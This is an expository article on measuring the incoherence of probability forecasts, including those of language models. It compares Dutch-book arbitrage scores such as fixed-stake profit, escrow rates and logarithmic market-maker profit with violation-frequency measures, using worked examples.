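# Scoring incoherent forecasts: guaranteed arbitrage profit compared with the frequency of violations

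## What makes a set of forecasts incoherent, and what a score must do

A set of probability forecasts is incoherent when no single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning a race that exactly one of them must win. Either forecast could be right on its own, but the two add up to 120% instead of 100%, so anyone can see before the election that they are inconsistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this example, with the Democratic and Republican parties as the candidates, to introduce a way of testing language models by asking a model many logically related questions separately and scoring how inconsistent its answers are.

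Two common scores measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is. One is how much money an arbitrageur, a trader who looks for riskless profit, could be sure to win by betting against the forecasts. The other is how often the forecasts break a rule of probability by more than a set tolerance.

### Events, tuples, checks and gaps

An event is something that will either happen or not, such as "candidate A wins". A tuple is a small group of logically related questions about events, here (A, not A), which a tester scores together. A consistency check is a rule of probability that the forecasts on a tuple must obey. Paleka and colleagues build each check from a logical relation among the questions (one is the negation of the other) and a condition the forecasts must meet when that relation holds (the two probabilities sum to 1). The gap, written δ, is the amount by which the forecasts miss the condition.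 For the two candidates, each forecast at 0.6, δ = |0.6 + 0.6 − 1| = 0.2.

A pair of forecasts for A and not A can be drawn as a point in a square, with the forecast for A on the horizontal axis and the forecast for not A on the vertical axis. If A happens, the outcome is the corner (1, 0), and if it doesn't, the outcome is the corner (0, 1). A probability distribution is a weighted average of these two corners, so the coherent pairs, which are those that some distribution could produce, form the straight line between them. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5).

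The same construction works for any number of events. Each way the world can turn out gives one corner, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that does not. The weighted averages of these corners form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose measuring incoherence as some kind of distance from the forecasts to this solid. In the simplest case, a negation pair, this distance gives the gap again, since twice the squared distance to the line equals δ². For the two candidates, this is 2 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.04.

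Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. In the table, P(A) stands for the probability that the forecaster states for A.

| Check | Questions in the tuple | Condition on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, which means the same as A | P(A) = P(B) |
| Consequence | A; B, which must happen if A does | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
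| Or | A; B; A or B | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
| And-or | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional probability | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | A; B given A; C given A and B; A, B and C together | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) |
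| Expected evidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

Under the "and" check, if A has a 70% chance and B has a 60% chance, "A and B" must have at least a 30% chance, so a forecaster who gives it 20% misses the condition by 0.1. The expected evidence check requires today's probability of A to equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster would hold after learning whether B happened. If B has a 50% chance, and A has an 80% chance if B happens and a 40% chance if it does not, the forecast for A must be 60%.

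Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed a consequence check in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). In separate chats, the model gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% probability that Russia would control at least 75% of it. Controlling at least 75% implies controlling at least 70%, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, but it is 0.2 higher.

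Seven of the ten conditions are equalities and three (consequence, and, or) are inequalities. Hess and Levine explain the difference with the weather. The chances of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" together determine the chance of "rainy", which gives an equality. If "warm or rainy" is not among the questions, the only remaining constraint is that its implied probability, P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy), cannot exceed 1. The difference matters for scoring because the forecasts that satisfy an equality form a set with no thickness, like the line in the square, so almost any small error violates it. By contrast, a forecaster who gives 30% to A and 50% to its consequence B can be several points out on both and still satisfy the inequality.

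A forecaster can pass some consistency checks and still be incoherent. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. That forecaster fails conditional probability, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Coherence therefore depends on which questions are asked, and adding a question can expose an inconsistency but cannot remove one.

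### De Finetti's theorem

The link between incoherence and betting goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Suppose a forecaster treats each stated probability as the price at which they will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The forecaster with two 60% favourites will pay 60 cents for each ticket. An arbitrageur sells both for $1.20, pays out $1 whoever wins, and keeps 20 cents. If the forecasts were 40% each, the arbitrageur would buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1. A set of bets at the forecaster's own prices that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

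By de Finetti's theorem, forecasts are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem for a finite list of events: the forecaster is safe from a sure loss if and only if the stated probabilities extend to a probability measure over all events built from the list with "and", "or" and "not".

If some distribution matches all the prices, then under that distribution each ticket is worth its price on average. Every combination of bets therefore has an average profit of zero, so none can make a profit in every outcome. Conversely, if the forecasts lie outside the coherent set, a flat boundary can separate them from it because the set is convex. The direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the stakes of a Dutch book. For (0.6, 0.6), the boundary is a line parallel to the coherent set, so the stakes on the two tickets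 are equal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti used "incoherent" for degrees of belief that are open to a Dutch book. Some papers still define the word through bets. For example, *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) requires that no finite combination of bets has gains that are all positive or all negative. The theorem shows that this definition and the one based on probability distributions pick out the same forecasts, so a tester can use either. Looking for winning bets is often easier than looking for a distribution.

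### From a verdict to a score

The theorem is of limited use for comparing forecasters because it only distinguishes coherent forecasts from incoherent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a Dutch book with a person who gives 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation, and so loses two cents on the dollar. Under the theorem, someone who gave 0.99 to both would be classified as incoherent too, with nothing to separate the two cases.

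Small errors are also very common. A forecaster who thinks three outcomes are equally likely, and rounds to whole percentages, gives each one 33%. The total is 99%, so an arbitrageur can buy all three tickets for 99 cents and collect a dollar. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% with one random seed and at 50% with another, which is little reason to discard the model. But *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites an audit of a commercial model whose average gap on negation pairs was 0.064, about five times the noise of repeated calls. A strict test can't distinguish that model from one with noise alone, because it fails both.

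Filbry and colleagues nevertheless count any deviation as a violation and report only how often violations occur. They argue that the size of the profit is meaningless because, at fixed prices, the arbitrageur can double it by doubling every stake. They are right that an unlimited profit has no meaningful size, but this is a reason to limit the stakes, as later work does, rather than to stop measuring size. Their rule also treats small and large violations the same. In their own examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 50% and 55% to a Democrat winning and not winning the 2028 US presidential election, and 35% and 88% to China blockading and not blockading Taiwan before September 2026. The first pair's sum exceeds 1 by 0.05 and the second's by 0.23.

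A graded score can be used to measure either how bad the violations are or how often they exceed some tolerance, and these two measures can rank forecasters differently. Suppose two forecasters each give forecasts for ten negation pairs. The first has a gap of 0.02 on every pair, while the second has a gap of 0.2 on one pair and none on the other nine, so both have an average gap of 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.05, the violation rate (the share of tuples whose score exceeds the tolerance) is 0% for the first forecaster and 10% for the second. With a tolerance of 0.01, it is 100% for the first and still 10% for the second.

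The same score can measure both the severity and the frequency of incoherence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) computes the fixed-stake profit, L, for 100 sets of forecasts about stock returns. L is the largest guaranteed profit at unchanging prices with the total stake capped at one unit. For one model, the mean profit is about 0.002, and the profit reaches 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases, 0.005 in 15 and 0.01 in 6. The mean measures severity, and the three counts measure frequency at three tolerances.

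Any score must be zero when the forecasts pass the check and positive when they fail it. Paleka and colleagues also want the score to grow smoothly with the inconsistency, so that noise adds little to it, and want scores from different checks to share a unit, so that they can be meaningfully added. The raw gap grows smoothly, but they object that it treats (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) alike, since both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. Whether a gap of 0.1 should count for more near certainty than near even odds is a judgment call, and the scores differ in how they weight it.

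### The "frequentist metric" is not a frequency

Paleka and colleagues' "arbitrage metric" is the largest guaranteed profit against a market maker whose prices move as one trades (the market-maker profit, V). Their "frequentist metric" is the gap divided by the spread that sampling noise would produce (the noise-scaled gap, G). Its name refers to the frequentist school of statistics, from which the underlying hypothesis test comes, and not to a count of violations. Like V, G is a graded score on a single tuple. Two forecasts of 60% on a negation pair give G ≈ 0.29, and two of 55% give G ≈ 0.14.

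Calculating a frequency of violations requires setting a tolerance and counting the tuples that exceed it. The paper does this for both scores, with a tolerance of 0.129 for G and 0.01 for V. For OpenAI's o1-mini, on negation pairs built from questions on forecasting platforms, the average G is 0.26 and the violation rate from G is 61%, while the average V is 0.07 and the violation rate from V is 58%. The two rates are comparable because the tolerances were chosen to match on simple examples, but the averages are not, since they are in different units.

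### Coherence without outcomes, and without accuracy

These scores require only the forecasts and the logical relations among the questions, not the outcomes, so a tester can score forecasts about events years away. Andrews and Sarkar did so for stock returns two, five and ten years after the forecast date, and Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 tuples from questions that resolve in 2028.

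But coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar describe a dogmatist who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Those forecasts are absurd but coherent, because putting all the probability on one outcome still gives a valid probability distribution.

Incoherence is also a poor guide to calibration, meaning whether stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. Kato constructs a forecaster who always knows whether A will happen and answers 0% or 100% accordingly, but always answers 50% to "not A". If A happens half the time, both series of answers match the frequencies, so the forecaster is calibrated on each question taken separately. Yet every pair of answers misses the negation condition by 0.5. A tester who used the average gap or the 100% violation rate to measure miscalibration on the separate questions would wrongly conclude that the forecaster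 was severely miscalibrated.

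## Guaranteed profit at fixed odds, and how to limit the stakes

At fixed prices, the profit from a Dutch book grows in proportion to the stakes. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) observe that the size of the bets reflects how much the gambler wants to bet rather than how incoherent the prices are.

The guaranteed profit is therefore either zero or unlimited, so any graded score based on it must either cap the stakes or divide the profit by them. The two methods are equivalent, because the most an arbitrageur can guarantee with a total stake of 1 equals the highest achievable ratio of guaranteed profit to total stake. Choosing what to cap is harder. The cap could apply to the money the arbitrageur risks, the money the forecaster risks, or the face value of the tickets, and these choices can give scores that differ by a factor of twenty on the same forecasts.

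### The linear program

Andrews and Sarkar cap the face value. Their method starts from a list of events E₁, …, Eₙ and the outcomes ω₁, …, ωₘ, which are the possible combinations of the events happening or not happening. A matrix M has one row for each event and one column for each outcome. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise.

The arbitrageur chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, meaning the number of $1 tickets to buy at the forecaster's price pᵢ. A negative stake means selling tickets. In outcome j, the bet on event i earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), and the whole portfolio earns the sum of these amounts. The fixed-stake profit L is what the portfolio earns in its worst outcome, when the arbitrageur picks the stakes to make that worst outcome as good as possible:

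L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

L is never negative, because the arbitrageur can always decline to bet. For the two candidates at 60% each, the best portfolio sells half a ticket on each. The arbitrageur takes in 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whoever wins, so L = 0.10, half the gap of 0.2.

The problem can be written as a linear program, even though the formula contains a minimum and absolute values. To handle the minimum, the program maximizes a variable t while requiring the profit in every outcome to be at least t, which gives one linear inequality per outcome. At the optimum, t equals the profit in the worst outcome. Splitting each stake into two nonnegative amounts, one bought and one sold, removes the absolute values. A standard solver then finds the exact optimum.

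The size of the program depends on the number of outcomes. A tuple of two to four questions has at most sixteen, but n unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2ⁿ. Even deciding whether a set of probabilities is consistent is NP-complete (De Bona and Finger, 2014, *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*), so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, solvers use column generation, which adds outcomes to the program only when needed, and can handle thousands of probabilities.

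### Why the profit equals a distance

L has a second meaning that involves no betting. It is the largest single correction needed to reach the nearest coherent forecast, where "nearest" means that this largest correction is as small as possible. In symbols,

L(p) = min over coherent q of [ max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ| ].

Half of the proof is elementary. Any coherent forecast q comes from a probability distribution under which event i happens with probability qᵢ, so a portfolio with stakes b earns Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) on average. The portfolio's guaranteed profit is what it earns in the worst outcome, which cannot exceed this average. Since the stakes total at most 1, the average cannot exceed the largest of the corrections |qᵢ − pᵢ|. The guaranteed profit is therefore at most the largest correction for every coherent q, including the q that makes the largest correction as small as possible.

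To show that some portfolio earns that much, Andrews and Sarkar treat the problem as a game between the arbitrageur, who chooses stakes, and an opponent, who chooses a probability distribution over the outcomes to minimize the arbitrageur's average profit. Once the stakes are chosen, the opponent does best by putting all the probability on the arbitrageur's worst outcome, so the value of the game is L. The average profit is linear in the stakes and linear in the distribution, and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, so by the minimax theorem the value is the same if the opponent moves first.

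In the reversed game, the opponent commits to a distribution first, so the arbitrageur knows the correct price qᵢ of every ticket. The arbitrageur puts the whole stake on the ticket with the largest error and earns max |qᵢ − pᵢ|. The opponent anticipates this and picks the distribution that makes the largest error as small as possible. This minimum is the distance in the formula. For the two candidates, the nearest coherent forecast is 50% each, and both corrections are 0.10.

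The equality also limits how much incoherence rounding can produce. Andrews and Sarkar ask models for probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding a coherent forecast changes each probability by at most 0.00005, and L cannot exceed that amount. For whole percentages, the bound is 0.005. The forecaster who gives 33% to each of three equally likely outcomes is within this bound, with L = 0.01/3, or about 0.0033.

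### Three forecasts about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the method with a language model's forecasts of a stock's next daily return, z, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less.

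| Event | Price | z from −1 to 0 | z from 0 to 1 | z elsewhere | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |
| z from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| z from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |

The three middle columns are the matrix M. The arbitrageur buys a third of a ticket on each half of the range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range for 0.2722. If z lands between −1 and 1, one of the purchased tickets pays a third of a dollar, which the arbitrageur passes to the holder of the sold ticket. If z lands elsewhere, nobody pays anything. The arbitrageur keeps the difference, about 0.0111, in all three outcomes.

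No portfolio on these events does better, because there is a coherent forecast at the same distance. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, where the first two sum to the third to within rounding. L is therefore at most 0.0111, and since the portfolio already guarantees that much, L is 0.0111.

Here, as for the two candidates, L is the gap divided by the number of forecasts, but this shortcut doesn't always work. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, three events, exactly one of which must happen, have prices of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. Betting on all three gives 0.6/3 = 0.20, but betting on only the last two gives 0.5/2 = 0.25. The larger figure is right under the distance formula, because cutting every price by 0.20 would leave the first event with a probability of −0.10. The first price can fall by at most 0.1, so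 the other two must fall by a total of 0.5, or 0.25 each.

### Dividing by the money at risk

The idea of scoring incoherence by a rate of loss is much older than its use on language models. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment and divide the sure loss by the amount invested. They call this amount an escrow: the money a party must set aside to cover the most it can lose on the bet. In their papers the "bookie" is the incoherent party, here the forecaster, and the "gambler" is the arbitrageur. (Some philosophers use "bookie" for the arbitrageur instead.)

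The buyer of a $1 ticket at price p can lose p, and the seller can lose 1 − p. If the forecasts are too high, the gambler (the arbitrageur) sells, so their escrow is 1 − p per ticket and the bookie's is p. If the forecasts are too low, the gambler buys and the escrows are reversed. The two escrows always add up to $1, the face value of the ticket. The 2002 paper therefore measures the size of a single bet in three ways: by the gambler's escrow, the bookie's escrow, or the face value, which it calls the neutral normalisation.

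A Dutch book contains several bets, so the sizes have to be combined. One tempting approach is to ask how much a party could lose on the whole portfolio, but the arbitrageur in a Dutch book cannot lose anything overall, and the divisor would be zero. Schervish and colleagues require the combined size to depend only on the sizes of the separate bets, because netting gains against losses already does part of the work of measuring incoherence. They add seven conditions:

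- Multiplying every bet by a constant multiplies the combined size by the same constant.
- The order of the bets makes no difference.
- Enlarging a bet never reduces the combined size.
- A bet that needs no escrow adds nothing.
- The combined size never exceeds the sum of the separate sizes.
- Small changes in the bets make small changes in the combined size.
- The combined size of a single bet is its own size.

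The largest function that meets these conditions is the sum of the separate bet sizes, and the smallest is the maximum of those sizes. Three ways to size a bet and two ways to combine the sizes give six measures. L is the "neutral/sum" measure, which divides by the sum of the face values.

With the two candidates at 0.6 each, the arbitrageur sells one ticket on each and makes 0.2. Dividing this profit by the gambler's escrow, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, gives a rate of 0.25. Dividing it by the bookie's escrow, 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, gives 0.167, and dividing it by the total face value of 2 gives 0.10.

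Suppose exactly one of ten events must happen and the forecaster gives each of them a probability of 0.05. The arbitrageur buys all ten tickets for $0.50 and collects $1, a profit of $0.50. Dividing this profit by the most the arbitrageur could lose on the separate bets, 10 × $0.05 = $0.50, gives a rate of 1. Dividing it by the most the forecaster could lose on them, 10 × $0.95 = $9.50, gives 0.053, and dividing it by the total face value of $10 gives 0.05. These results match the general formulas in the 2002 paper, which give the three rates as (1 − q)/q, (1 − q)/(n − q) and (1 − q)/n for n such events whose prices add up to q < 1.

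| Divisor | Two events at 0.6 | Ten events at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's escrow, summed | 0.25 | 1 |
| Bookie's escrow, summed | 0.167 | 0.053 |
| Face value, summed (L) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gambler's escrow, largest bet | 0.50 | 10 |
| Bookie's escrow, largest bet | 0.333 | 0.526 |
| Face value, largest bet | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Using the gambler's escrow instead of face value changes the summed rate for the ten events by a factor of twenty. The ranking also depends on the measure. The forecaster with two events is twice as incoherent as the one with ten under L, but a quarter as incoherent under the gambler's escrow. The forecaster with ten events is also the more incoherent one when we divide by the face value of the largest bet.

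De Bona and Finger show that the escrow rates are also distances, with corrections measured in relative terms. The nearest coherent forecast gives each of the ten events a probability of 0.10. L measures the move from 0.05 to 0.10 as five percentage points. The gambler's rate measures it relative to the 5 cents the arbitrageur pays for a ticket, which makes it a 100% increase. The bookie's rate measures it relative to the forecaster's own outlay of 95 cents, which would have to fall by 5.3% to reach 90 cents. Whether the forecaster is slightly or wildly incoherent depends on which measure one cares about. An investor choosing where to put limited capital has reason to care about the gambler's rate.

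The escrow rates are unreliable at the extremes. Suppose a forecaster will buy tickets on an event that cannot happen. The arbitrageur who sells them risks nothing, so the gambler's rate is infinite. The forecaster loses the entire price, so the bookie's rate is 1 whether the price is 1 cent or 90 cents, but it drops to 0 when the price reaches zero. L is 0.01 at 1 cent and 0.90 at 90 cents. Language models sometimes answer 0% or 100%, and one such answer could make a tester's average gambler's rate infinite.

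The divisor can change which bets make the best Dutch book. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, consider three events, exactly one of which must happen, priced at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Selling all three tickets makes 0.5 on a gambler's escrow of 1.5, a rate of 1/3. Leaving out the third ticket cuts the profit to 0.3 but the escrow to 0.7, so the rate rises to 3/7. The third ticket ties up 0.8 to earn 0.2, which makes it a poor sale for an arbitrageur with limited capital. Under the other two summed divisors, selling all three is better. When the prices are 0.5 each, again totalling 1.5, all three tickets are worth selling under every summed divisor and the gambler's rate is 1/3.

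### The dispute over overall incoherence

Schervish and colleagues do not settle on one divisor, but in their 2002 paper they lean towards face value on mathematical grounds. With finitely many bets, the neutral rates change continuously with the prices. They also respect dominance, meaning that if one forecaster always loses more than another on the same bets, the first has the higher neutral rate for those bets. The escrow rates need extra assumptions for both properties. Schervish and colleagues lacked a practical interpretation of the neutral rates, since neither party to a bet sets aside its face value. De Bona and Finger's theorem, which has a precursor in Robert Nau's 1981 work, supplies one for L, the distance to the nearest coherent forecast.

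The philosopher Julia Staffel has a different objection to L, which she calls the swamping problem: the worst inconsistency hides all the others. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) wants a measure of how incoherent a person's degrees of belief are as a whole, to tell when an imperfect thinker has come closer to the ideal. She also rejects an earlier proposal by Lyle Zynda, which compares people by which parts of their beliefs are coherent, because it ignores how far the numbers are off.

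Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to both sides of one question and 50% to both sides of an unrelated one, and another gives 60% to both sides of both questions. The second forecaster has twice as many inconsistencies, but L is 0.10 for each. A second Dutch book doubles both the profit and the total stake, so the ratio of profit to stake stays the same. More generally, merging two books gives a ratio between their separate ratios, so an arbitrageur who wants the highest ratio will use only the better book. In one of Staffel's examples, a person gives 0.6 to a statement, 0.5 to its negation and 0.9 to a tautology. Betting on the tautology alone gives a ratio of 0.10 and betting on the pair alone gives 0.05, so L is 0.10 with or without the pair.

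Capping each stake separately, instead of capping their total, solves this problem. The resulting measure divides the guaranteed profit by the face value of the largest bet. It gives the two forecasters 0.2 and 0.4. The person who doubts the tautology gets 0.2, of which 0.1 comes from the pair. De Bona and Finger prove that this measure equals the Manhattan distance, which is the smallest possible total of the corrections needed to make the forecasts coherent, just as L equals the smallest possible value of the largest correction.

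They first had to repair Staffel's version of the measure. As they describe it, she allowed only stakes of −1, 0 or 1 on each event, and they prove that some incoherent forecasts then can't be exploited by any Dutch book. For example, suppose four candidates are running, and a forecaster gives 40% to "A or B wins", 40% to "B or C wins", 40% to "A or C wins" and 70% to "A, B or C wins". The three 40% forecasts should add up to 140%, twice the 70% forecast, because A, B and C each appear in two pairs, but they add up to only 120%. An arbitrageur who can trade only whole tickets, with at most one per event, can't exploit this. With half-tickets, the arbitrageur can buy half a ticket on each pair for 60 cents in total and sell a full ticket on the trio for 70 cents. If A, B or C wins, two of the half-tickets pay out and cover the ticket sold, so the arbitrageur always keeps 10 cents. Allowing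 any stake between −1 and 1 therefore restores the rule that only coherent forecasts score zero.

De Bona and Finger do not think betting arguments are enough to choose between the two distances, because each corresponds to a sensible limit on stakes. They would choose the one whose properties suit a given use. The Manhattan distance is super-additive, meaning that the score of a set of forecasts is at least the sum of the scores of its separate parts. L is not super-additive, but it always stays between 0 and 1, while the Manhattan distance can keep growing as a tester asks more questions.

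De Bona and Finger prove that no measure can combine three attractive properties: changing continuously, giving zero only to coherent forecasts, and ignoring any forecast that plays no part in a smallest inconsistent group. In their proof, a forecaster gives slightly more than 50% to "A and B", 50% to "A but not B", and 80% to A. If the first forecast is 51%, it conflicts with the second because they add up to 101%. The forecast for A is consistent with each of them singly, so the measure would ignore it. The score would then be close to zero, and would approach zero as the 51% approached 50%. But at exactly 50% the three forecasts are badly incoherent, since the two parts of A add up to 100% and A has only 80%. L avoids a jump there by always counting the forecast for A, and is 0.07 at 51% and 0.067 at 50%. De Bona and Finger keep continuity and weaken the requirement to ignore such forecasts.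 This seems right for noisy language models, where a one-point change in an answer shouldn't change the score abruptly.

A more basic objection is that we can't judge how useful a set of forecasts is from any measure of sure loss. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, raises it against an argument in Staffel's later book *Unsettled Thoughts* that reducing one's exposure to Dutch books is a practical gain. Konek's example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but gives 0.2 to both heads and tails, so L is 0.30. Joshua could move halfway towards the nearest coherent forecast, reaching (0.35, 0.35), or halfway towards the known chances, reaching (0.2, 0.5). Either move cuts L to 0.15, but the second leaves him with much better forecasts. Under the true chances, his expected Brier score (the squared error summed over the two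 forecasts, where lower is better) is 0.41 after the second move and 0.545 after the first.

The first move can also make his decisions worse. Suppose Joshua must choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The second option is better if the probability of heads is below 1/3, and at the true chances it averages 4.6, compared with 3.8 for the first. Using his original 0.2 for heads, he chooses the second option. Using 0.35, he switches to the first, which is worse, although his exposure to sure loss has halved. If he instead uses his probability for tails, he chooses the worse option both at the original 0.2 and at 0.35, because that probability must exceed 2/3 for him to choose the second option.

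Konek accepts that a Dutch book is a sure sign of a defect, because some coherent alternative to the incoherent forecasts is guaranteed to guide action better. But he argues that the size of the sure loss does not measure how serious the defect is. He would instead use strictly proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true probabilities. Such rules can represent the average loss from acting on a forecast across many possible decisions. The choice of rule matters, because different rules give different weight to different decisions, and a small step towards coherence can improve the score under one rule but not under another.

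The example is a good reason not to treat a fall in L as an improvement in a forecaster's advice. It is a weaker objection to using L to measure how far a set of forecasts is from coherence, which is all a tester can observe without outcomes or known chances. Staffel's objection matters more for that use because it concerns which inconsistencies affect the score. L is adequate for a small tuple that tests one relation, since there are few smaller inconsistencies for a large one to obscure. For a large set of questions with many separate inconsistencies, the Manhattan distance better reflects the overall inconsistency.

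However, none of the summed divisors gives extra weight to errors near certainty on a negation pair. The arbitrageur makes 0.1 on the pair (0.5, 0.6) by selling both tickets, and 0.1 on the pair (0.89, 0.01) by buying both. In both cases the gambler's escrow is 0.9, the bookie's is 1.1 and the face value is 2, so dividing the profit by each gives rates of 0.111, 0.091 and 0.05. Scoring the two pairs differently requires prices that move with each trade.

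## Guaranteed profit against a market maker that moves its prices

At fixed prices, an arbitrageur's hundredth ticket costs as much as the first. In a real market, buying raises a price and selling lowers it. An arbitrageur who exploits inconsistent prices therefore also corrects them, and the opportunity disappears once the prices are coherent. The market-maker profit, V, is the largest profit that the arbitrageur can guarantee by trading as the prices move.

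### The logarithmic market maker

A market maker is a dealer who is always ready to buy or sell at a quoted price. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) builds an automated market maker from the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. A trader who changes the price in Hanson's market receives the score of the new price minus the score of the old one. Moving the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens, and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not. The logarithms are natural and the amounts are in dollars.

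For example, a trader who raises a price from 50% to 80% gains $0.47 if the event happens and loses $0.92 if it doesn't. This is equivalent to buying 1.39 tickets as the price climbs, each of which pays $1 if the event happens. The number of tickets equals the change in the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The tickets cost $0.92 in total, or about $0.66 each.

Because no price can rise above 1, a trader can earn at most −log p₀ on an event that happens, where p₀ is the opening price. If the opening price is 50%, the limit is 69 cents, however many tickets the trader buys. The profit is therefore finite without a cap on stakes, unless the forecaster gives exactly 0% to something that happens or 100% to something that doesn't.

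In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson lists the design problems for such a market, including the risk that errors in calculating probabilities turn the market maker into a "money pump". Paleka and colleagues measure this risk by imagining a separate market for each question in a tuple, with the forecaster's stated probability as the opening price, and asking how much profit an arbitrageur could guarantee.

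Let the stated forecasts be p₁, …, pₙ and let the arbitrageur move the prices to r₁, …, rₙ. Then

V(p) = max over r of [ min over outcomes of Σᵢ (profit on question i) ],

where the profit on question i is log(rᵢ/pᵢ) if event i happens and log((1 − rᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ)) if it does not. The minimum covers only the outcomes that the logical relation among the questions allows.

For the two candidates at 60% each, the arbitrageur lowers both prices to 50%. Whoever wins, the arbitrageur loses 0.182 on the winner and gains 0.223 on the loser, so V = 0.041. To do this, the arbitrageur sells 0.405 of a ticket on each candidate at an average price of 55 cents, taking in 44.6 cents and paying out 40.5 cents, for a profit of 4.1 cents. At a fixed price of 60 cents, the same tickets would have made 8.1 cents, about twice as much. The arbitrageur stops at 50% because below that price, selling one ticket on each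 candidate would bring in less than the dollar owed on the winner.

### Two answers to the same question

In a paraphrase check by Paleka and colleagues, the forecaster gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to a rewording of it. The arbitrageur should sell tickets on the first and buy tickets on the second until both prices reach the same value, p. If the final prices differed, replacing both with their average would raise the profit in every outcome, because the logarithm of an average is larger than the average of the logarithms.

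If the event happens, the arbitrageur earns

log(p/0.7) + log(p/0.4) = 2 log p − log 0.28,

and if it doesn't, the arbitrageur earns

log((1 − p)/0.3) + log((1 − p)/0.6) = 2 log(1 − p) − log 0.18.

The first amount is positive when p is above √0.28 = 0.529, and the second when p is below 1 − √0.18 = 0.576. Any price in between guarantees some profit. Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal:

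p²/0.28 = (1 − p)²/0.18, which gives p/(1 − p) = √(0.28/0.18) = 1.247 and p = 0.555.

Putting this price back into either expression gives a profit of 0.095. The same steps with two forecasts a and b give

V = −2 log( √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) ).

The new price is the average of the two forecasts in log-odds. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 have log-odds of 0.847 and −0.405, which average 0.221, or a probability of 55.5%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. With n wordings of one question, the arbitrageur again moves every price to the average log-odds, and V is −n log(g + h). Here g is the geometric mean of the forecasts, and h is the geometric mean of their complements (1 minus each forecast). For three forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, V is 0.043.

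A negation pair is a paraphrase pair in disguise, since a forecast of b for "not A" implies a forecast of 1 − b for A. Substituting 1 − b for b gives

V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

With both forecasts at 0.6, each square root is 0.490, and V is again 0.041. For 0.5 and 0.6, V is about 0.010, and for 0.5 and 0.51 it is about 0.0001, so a gap one tenth the size produces a hundredth of the profit. Hess and Levine derive an approximation for small gaps that makes this pattern visible:

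V ≈ δ² / [(1 − a + b)(1 + a − b)].

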